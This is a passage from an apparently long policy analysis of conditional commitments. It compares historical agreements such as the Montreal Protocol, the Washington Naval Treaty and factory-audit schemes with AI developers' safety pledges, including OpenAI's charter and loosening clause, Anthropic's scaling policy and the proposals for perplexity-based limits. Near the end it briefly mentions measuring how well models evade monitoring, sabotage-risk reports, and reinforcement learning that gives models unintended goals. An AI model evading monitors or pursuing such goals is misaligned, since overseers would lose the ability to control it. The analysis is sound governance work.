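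Members also paid developing countries' costs of complying. Barrett considers this important to the trade ban's fairness, because the ban could otherwise punish countries that had damaged the ozone layer but had little interest in protecting it. The payments also gave poor countries a reason to join besides avoiding the ban.

The treaty probably got started mainly because action cost little, and it probably became nearly universal mainly because of the trade ban and payments. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) gives more of the credit to credible sanctions and enforcement. But sanctions and enforcement might have failed if replacing CFCs had been very expensive, because Barrett's own theory implies that deterring free-riders would have required harsher penalties, which are less credible.

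### Europe's offer to cut more

In 2007, European leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2020. They said they would raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries accepted "comparable" reductions and richer developing countries contributed "adequately", according to Irish parliamentary records (Oireachtas, 2007).

At the Copenhagen climate talks in December 2009, other major powers didn't match the EU's conditional offer to cut CO2 emissions by 30%, according to Terra Daily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts*. In 2010, the European Commission said in answers published by EUbusiness that the conditions had not yet been met. The offer was still open in late 2011, according to Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*, and the EU's lead climate negotiator ruled out relaxing its conditions. The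 new global agreement the EU had hoped for did not come, according to Climate Policy Info Hub.

The EU had made conditional offers before. In 1992, it proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries adopted the same one, and in 1997 it offered a 15 percent cut in emissions if they did the same. The other countries refused both times. The EU dropped the tax and settled for a cut of 8 percent at Kyoto.

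One party's conditional offer is often too small to change another's mind. In the six-developer game, a developer still loses a point if only one rival promises to match its restraint, and gains only if two do. The EU was a large emitter, but its conditional offer was only the difference between a 20 and a 30 percent emissions cut, because other countries would benefit from the first 20 percent whatever they did.

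The condition was also hard to judge. Barrett (2008) points out that equal percentage cuts from 1990 levels would not have required equal sacrifices. Emissions in the EU's formerly communist members had fallen sharply as their economies changed, and by 2005 the EU's total emissions were already almost 8 percent below the 1990 level. A country that didn't want to match the offer could reasonably object to the comparison, and the EU could always have called another country's effort inadequate.

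*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* considers a more flexible arrangement, in which countries promise to match one another's emissions cuts at a chosen rate. In its model, countries can cooperate this way if their promises are binding. If countries are free to break their promises, emissions return to their starting level.

### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, meant to prevent a naval arms race after the First World War, was a more successful exchange of promises. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

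Each country had a reason to accept naval limits because its rivals accepted them too. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, making it less of a threat. This agreement was easier to reach and check than a promise about carbon emissions because it involved few countries, set limits in tons and covered large ships.

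The Washington Naval Treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The negotiators discussed such limits but gave up because the dispute grew so heated, according to Naval Gazing (2018). They limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and the calibre of its guns, to 8 inches. Navies soon treated these maximums as the standard for new cruisers. Pen & Sword Books' *Warships After Washington* reports that the treaty effectively banned new battleships for a decade and led to a greater emphasis on large cruisers.

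The negotiators foresaw some ways around the rules. They limited aircraft carriers to ten 8-inch guns, for instance, so that nobody could put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier. But the treaty also let each country turn two unfinished or existing capital ships into carriers, which encouraged navies to convert some hulls instead of scrapping them, according to a U.S. Navy history page.

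The treaty remained beneficial after competition shifted to cruisers. A 10,000-ton cruiser was far smaller than the 35,000-ton battleships the treaty still permitted, so rivals were competing in cheaper ships. But the shift created a new problem for Britain, which wanted seventy cruisers to police its empire and couldn't afford that many of the largest type. According to Weapons and Warfare, Britain sought lower limits on cruisers in 1927 and again in 1930.

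In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan closed the gap in the rules by agreeing to limit their total cruiser tonnage too. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* calls this the last successful naval disarmament treaty between the wars, but its success was brief because Japan came to resent its lower limits as unfair and didn't stay in the agreement.

### Designing an agreement that holds

The Montreal Protocol took effect once enough countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for a large enough share of consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so everyone could tell when it was in force. An agreement between AI developers might start when companies with, say, two-thirds of the computing power used to train the most capable models had signed, but that would require a trustworthy count of the computing power. A vaguer condition, such as "when other leading developers take comparable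 precautions", would let a reluctant company argue indefinitely that its rivals had not done enough.

Kyoto shows that a measurable trigger isn't enough. If a developer gains 3 points by staying out, members must be able to take away more than 3 points, and must prefer doing so to tolerating the outsider. For example, large customers might refuse to buy from developers that hadn't signed, or governments might restrict those developers' access to AI chips. Developers that gain little from restraint may need payment as well. A penalty alone might force them to join, but they would then have a strong reason to look for a way out.

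The limits must also cover the other ways competitors could keep racing. If developers limited only the size of their training runs, they could use more computing power for each answer from a finished model, much as navies put more effort into cruisers. They could also move work to a company or country outside the agreement. A broader limit would prevent some of this, but it would be harder to define and might be harder to negotiate, as the cruiser dispute showed.

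Members will therefore have to revise their rules as they discover gaps. Countries renegotiated the Montreal Protocol several times in roughly its first decade, while the naval powers took eight years to limit their total cruiser tonnage. AI developers can change their training methods in months, so they would need to agree at the start on who could revise the limits and how quickly.

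## Conditional pledges by AI developers

AI developers have written two kinds of condition into their safety policies. A loosening clause lets a developer relax its precautions if a rival is careless, while a tightening clause obliges it to take more precautions if its rivals do. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all had some form of loosening clause. Tightening clauses were much rarer, and the best-known one, in OpenAI's charter, dated from 2018.

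The choice between a tightening and a loosening clause matters mainly when developers can't tell what their rivals are doing. If they always could, they would be careful under either clause whenever their rivals were. Suppose a developer has five careful rivals and an 80 percent chance of getting good evidence about each. It will have good evidence about all five only about 33 percent of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A tightening clause that requires good evidence about every rival would therefore leave the developer free to race about two-thirds of the time, even though all its rivals are careful. A loosening clause would keep it restrained throughout, because it would never find evidence of carelessness.

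Now suppose one of the five companies is careless. The loosening clause releases the developer if it finds this out, which happens 80 percent of the time, and the tightening clause never binds it. So a loosening clause tends to keep the developer cautious when information is poor, but one careless company can be enough to release it.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for restraint, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but it contained neither kind of clause. It called for the pause to be verifiable and to include every important developer, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused.

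The letter was a request, and no laboratory had promised to stop if the others did. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. This may have satisfied the letter's terms for a while, but he didn't offer it in exchange for anything, and no rival reciprocated. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

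Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because laboratories couldn't have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so he compares studying their safety to learning about human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, there was no multipolar trap, because developers would have lost more than they gained even from a joint pause. But a pause might have given governments time to write laws or work out how to verify a later pause, and neither task depends much on how capable the models are. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

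### OpenAI's charter and its 2025 clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an unusually generous conditional pledge. The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

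The idea addresses a real cause of racing, because a company that would help the winner has little reason to cut corners to beat it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind a rival's victory less. With μ at 1 and two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, lowering this enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level each chooses from 0.5 to 1.

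However, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and is careful enough. The clause also fits a race with a clear leader better than a close one, in which neither company has to concede that the other will get there first. Keeping the promise has also become far more expensive. OpenAI was a small research organisation in 2018, but today it would have to give up a business with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue.

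In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to loosen its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

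The public announcement is the most useful condition, since outsiders would at least learn that standards were falling. The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a careless release creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each can say that it has added only a tenth as much risk as the careless company, but together they have raised the danger from 5 to 7.5 percent. The promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because it only requires each developer to be safer than the careless company.

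A loosening clause could in principle discourage carelessness. In the repeated six-developer game, each developer's threat to abandon restraint kept the others restrained. But OpenAI's threat is deliberately mild, and the conditions that make the clause safer also make it a weaker deterrent. It would deter only a rival that valued OpenAI's caution.

### Anthropic's exception for reckless rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a much narrower exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a situation in which a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI could help to stop it.

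The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. It applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger, so it might lower its own required safeguards. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. This condition is more likely to arise than an emergency because competitive industries ordinarily include rivals with weaker safeguards.

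This exception was in a footnote, while the main text made firm promises. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training on any model at least as capable until that security was in place. If it couldn't protect a model adequately in the meantime, it would withdraw the model from use or even delete its weights, though it expected this to be rare. Many people took these promises as unconditional. The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, by an Anthropic employee who later pushed to change the policy, points out that the company had always been free to revise it. But the post accepts that it was easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

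### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the commitments the company will keep whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Existing protections remain among the commitments. Security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only an industry recommendation. The company no longer promises to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do.

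Its main reason is the multipolar trap. If one developer paused while the rest carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Believing this about itself can lead a developer to take more risks, even when the belief is true.

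Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change, some of them easier to check. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly, and that one company probably couldn't achieve the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

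The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Williams and Freund explain that such a declaration could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause.

Anthropic's latest model was close to one threshold when the company changed its policy. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it wasn't simply avoiding scrutiny. But it no longer promises, as it did under the old policy, to show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model crosses the removed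 threshold.

### What triggers the new commitments

Appendix A of the new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two can require Anthropic to delay development and release, but only when "highly capable" models exist or will soon exist. Version 3.0 defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic had earlier estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year in effective computing power, a measure that includes improvements in how efficiently developers use their chips. Two years of progress would therefore be an increase of about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

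The table shows when Anthropic must wait once it has such a model or is about to have one.

| Competitors' position | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Some have one or soon will, with strong evidence that all of these can make that argument | Yes, until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
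| Some have one or soon will, and at least one can't make that argument | No |
| The evidence is unclear | Anthropic uses its judgement |

A delay under the first row may end before the safeguards are ready. If the safeguards need six more months of work and the nearest rival is four months behind, Anthropic would wait for up to four months, until it lost its lead, and could then continue without them. Anthropic would have to match the rival's precautions under the second row if the rival was careful, but nothing in Appendix A would stop it from continuing if the rival was careless. The duty to delay therefore disappears in a close race with one reckless company, which is the case that worries people most.

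The remaining commitment applies when a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't promise to delay anything. This makes the "race to the top" company policy, but only for safeguards that meet the cost condition.

Amodei thinks such copying is a powerful force. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this approach but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic, by trying to stay ahead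 so that it can lead on safety, also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. He argues that this is a bad tradeoff if even the best precautions are inadequate.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without changing the three scenarios. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the policy now says that it would "strongly consider" doing so. That wording describes an attitude, so nobody could show that the company had violated it.

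Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also redefines "highly capable". A model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also qualifies if the company sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration looks likely. If AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, the threshold isn't met. A laboratory could therefore depend heavily on AI researchers and still have no duty to delay under Appendix A. Version 3.4 was still the latest on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

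### Was the change an improvement?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, though it believed it would lose its influence by doing so. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote to escape it, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its contribution to the danger was small. The third option, which it took, was to admit that it wouldn't pause alone and offer something else instead. Williams and Freund would rather the company be honest about the limits of a promise than make one it won't keep.

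Anthropic instead offered mostly information. Every three to six months, it now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including those it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself against them. If it relies on the argument that other companies' models are already just as dangerous, it must compare its precautions with theirs, explain how this affected its decision, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. This is a better check than the old footnote, which required no such approval. Still, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and chooses what to leave out of the public reports.

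They also think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public criticism and perhaps a government response, while a report that admits a high risk and justifies the release probably wouldn't. The change also gives up the credible warning that a real pause would have sent to everyone else. They consider this a smaller loss than others do, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also fear that rivals will use Anthropic's decision to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything extra in return, and that people who believed the old promise will trust the new ones less.

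They add that if the trap really is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation, and that it could have promised more that doesn't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. It could also have kept the pause and let an outside body decide when a rival's conduct justified an exception. The new policy says that third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments, but Anthropic replies that no established organisation yet does this kind of work.

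### Offers to slow down together

Anthropic moved closer to a conditional offer in June 2026, when the Anthropic Institute, its in-house research group, stated that the company would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. The statement wasn't binding, and developers still lacked a way to verify each other's slowdowns. The following month, AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter didn't commit any company either, but its signatories wanted the means to make such commitments possible.

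In his September essay, Amodei divided the task into three steps. First, each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Then the developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps needn't happen strictly in that order. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions. The limits on progress depend on the whole industry, and also on government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

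In a stag hunt, it makes sense for a developer to let in evaluators before slowing down. The developer gives up much less by letting them in than by slowing down, and the evaluations produce the evidence that rivals would need before slowing down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers would also need a way to punish those who kept racing.

Amodei also tried to change what his rivals believe about their own risk. He urged every frontier developer to act as though it had suffered OpenAI's July hacking incident, and noted that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. If this persuaded companies to trust their own precautions less, an agreement would be easier to reach.

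His rivals responded quickly, and within nine hours on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, but that some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. OpenAI's promise is more informative than the endorsements, because a company with outsiders in its offices will find it harder to cheat.

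Anthropic then unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It did so nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone. In an essay published the same day, Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Holding back a release means giving up sales, but it is a smaller sacrifice than halting development because a company can keep training a model that it isn't selling.

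*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that the unreleased model was very strong, so a single day's trading doesn't show that markets reward caution. But it is evidence against the assumption that a listed company's share price must fall if it delays a product.

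### Limits based on perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

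At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If that probability rose to 1/4, its perplexity would fall to 4. Lower loss and perplexity mean a better model, so a limit would be a value that nobody may go below for the time being.

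In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) summarises the idea of conditional pledges. Each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power because it reflects gains in efficiency. A developer that learns to use its chips twice as efficiently can build a stronger model within the same computing limit, but the improvement will show up in the model's perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point but isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Kaplan adds that researchers can use loss to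 forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. For a fair comparison, companies would have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training, and count words and word fragments in the same way.

Kaplan nevertheless thinks loss is a poor limit by itself. His first objection is that it measures only what a model learns from large amounts of text in that first stage, called pretraining, and not what it gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems well. According to his figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable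 o3.

Companies could also cheat easily. A developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and Kaplan thinks this would have almost no downside for the developer. If the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as navies turned to cruisers. Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to give a model goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

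He also suggests tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but companies would find them harder to agree on. Anthropic has revised its definition of accelerated AI research twice since February and admits that the concept has proved difficult to define. Companies could combine the approaches by stopping at whichever limit they reached first. A limit on loss might then have caught GPT-4.5, and one on overall capability might have caught o3. But each added measure would give a reluctant company something else to dispute.

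In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) more harshly calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be fair if each company could declare its own safeguards sufficient whenever it wanted to move on. But even temporary limits could delay a product if the companies set the milestones in advance and someone else judged whether they had met them.

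The exchange of data may prove more important than the proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but said that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December, "responding in kind". OpenAI had given competitors this information without any guarantee that they would do the same, and its closest rival did so within weeks. Developers give up much less by sharing figures than by delaying a model, but the exchange shows that at least these two can reciprocate.

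### The pledges side by side

The table compares the main pledges and proposals. Where a text leaves a question open, the entry gives the most natural reading.

| Pledge or proposal | Who must join | What counts | Who decides | What ends the restraint | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | One careful rival that is close to success | The rival's values, caution and progress | OpenAI | The terms of a separate agreement | Nothing |
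| Pause letter, 2023 | All AI laboratories | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Left open | At least six months passing | Governments step in |
| OpenAI's loosening clause, 2025 | Nobody | A rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | That release, if OpenAI's four conditions hold | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards |
| Anthropic's commitment when ahead, 2026 | Nobody | Whether a rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | A strong safety argument, or losing the lead | Anthropic may carry on once a rival catches up |
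| Anthropic's commitment when rivals are careful, 2026 | Every rival that has such a model or soon will | Whether each can show that it has contained the risk | Anthropic | Matching their precautions, or one of them becoming careless | Anthropic no longer has to wait |
| Anthropic Institute's statement, June 2026 | Other developers | Whether they have verifiably slowed or paused | Anthropic | Others speeding up again | Anthropic speeds up too |
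| Amodei's limits on progress, September 2026 | Frontier developers in democratic countries | Safety standards and the rate of progress | The companies, with government support and outside evaluators | Evaluators confirming that models are safe enough | A legal penalty, if governments pass a law |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | Each developer that adopts them | Perplexity and other measures | Each developer, unless they appoint a judge | Reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | It has broken a public promise |

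In most rows, the company that made the pledge also decides whether it applies. That company usually benefits from concluding that a rival isn't careful enough, or that the evidence is too weak to tell. It can reach either conclusion honestly, since it knows far more about its own precautions than about anyone else's.

Tightening clauses have a further problem if everyone adopts them. Suppose three developers each promise to meet a high standard once there is strong evidence that the other two already do. These promises would hold all three to the standard once they met it, but they don't require anyone to go first. All three could keep their promises while none met the standard, so the promises alone can't move them from racing to restraint. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by binding its members at the same time, once enough of them had ratified it. OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's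 Appendix A have no such provision, and neither names the companies whose participation would be enough.

In October, Anthropic announced that it plans to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development ready by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic could use the framework to be more specific. If it names the rivals that would have to join, a limit, a starting date and an outside judge, those rivals will have an offer they can accept or refuse.

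## Third-party enforcement in other industries

A penalty discourages cheating only if potential violators expect to face it. Enforcement therefore needs access to the facts, an inspector with no stake in the findings, a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, and someone willing to impose it. Suppose an inspector can see 80 percent of violations and honestly reports 80 percent of those, and a regulator fines 80 percent of the reported violators. Violators then pay only about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), so to deter cheating, the fine has to be almost twice what they gain from it.

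Responsible Care added outside auditors in 2005, but they checked procedures and had little visible effect. Polluting factories in India, clothing factories in Bangladesh and nuclear plants in the United States have all faced stronger enforcement, though each arrangement had a weakness.

### Who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

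A plant could shop around for a favourable report, so auditors won business by being lenient. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid an average of 24,000, and some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The board knew the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review, which made it less likely to catch a dishonest auditor. Industry sued to abolish the audits because the board didn't follow up on them, but lost.

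In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 of these plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

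The colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

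Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Judging by the colleges' measurements, auditors hid about two in three violations under the old rules and about one in seven under the new ones. If the board punished every violation that auditors reported, the new rules would lower the fine needed to deter a gain of 3 points from about 8.6 points to 3.5.

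Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant wasn't paying them. This is good evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, since these firms could report more honestly when the incentives changed.

### What the plants did next

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations more at the plants under the new rules than at the other plants. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

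The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Plants slightly over a limit probably had little reason to cut pollution, even when audits were honest, because the board rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where its inspectors found a plant exceeding a limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

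The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

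Although the board had helped to test the reform and approved it in 2012, it didn't put it into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors.

### Two schemes after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, the eight-storey Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killing 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. An engineer had declared the building unsafe the day before, but factory managers told employees to return or risk losing their jobs.

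*When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) recounts that private auditors had visited two of the five factories in Rana Plaza shortly before the building collapsed. But audits of working conditions didn't usually cover a building's structure. An executive at Primark, which bought clothes made in Rana Plaza, later said the company had never considered the structure a risk. It would inspect the inside of a factory, but not the floors above or below.

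Western clothing companies responded with two schemes. About 220 companies, many of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations. Another 29, nearly all North American and including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both schemes sent engineers to inspect factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards and published the results. Members agreed to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. A factory owner couldn't avoid repairs by hiring a more lenient inspector, and could lose many of the largest Western customers at once by refusing to make them.

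The schemes differed mainly in who could hold the clothing companies themselves to their promises. Under the Accord, the unions could take a company to binding arbitration and have a court in its home country enforce the result. Accord members also promised to maintain their purchases from Bangladesh for two years, so that factory owners would have orders coming in while they invested in repairs. Alliance members were legally required only to pay their fees. Companies dominated the Alliance's board, and unions could only advise. Outsiders therefore had less power over an Alliance member that didn't want to lose a cheap supplier.

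A factory that punished workers for reporting dangers also became ineligible to supply any Accord member, while the Alliance let each company decide whether to keep buying from it. In one case, a factory forced nine workers to resign after their union reported that the building was overloaded. The Accord ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay, and it complied. In another case, the owner closed the factory instead of complying.

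### How the repairs compare

The table gives figures from Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu (2018), in *Five Years After Rana Plaza*, a New York University report.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories first inspected | 2,022 | 836 |
| Active factories in 2018 | 1,631 | 666 |
| Safety problems fixed | 85% | 88% |
| Factories that had finished their initial repairs | 127 | 330 |
| Factories suspended for not making repairs | 96 | 168 |

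The Alliance closed at the end of that year. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018), the Alliance's final report said that 93 percent of problems had been fixed, 428 factories had finished their repairs, and 178 had been cut off. The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018) adds that factories had fixed 90 percent of the problems most critical to life safety.

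These numbers aren't a fair test of the two schemes, although they show the voluntary one doing at least as well as the binding one. The Alliance suspended about a fifth of the factories it inspected, compared with a twentieth for the Accord. Suspending slow factories raises the average for those that remain. If 80 factories have fixed 95 percent of their problems and 20 have fixed 40 percent, the average is 84 percent, but it rises to 95 if the scheme suspends the 20. The Alliance also had far fewer factories to supervise, and counted a factory as finished once it had reached "substantial completion". Both schemes reported their own figures.

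The two schemes weren't independent of each other either. They agreed on common technical standards, accepted each other's inspections and shared many factories. Donaghey and Reinecke also found that comparisons with the Accord pushed the Alliance to raise its standards, and they conclude that the Alliance was stronger than it would have been on its own. For example, the Alliance created a labour committee under similar pressure, then added a rule against punishing workers after the committee asked for one.

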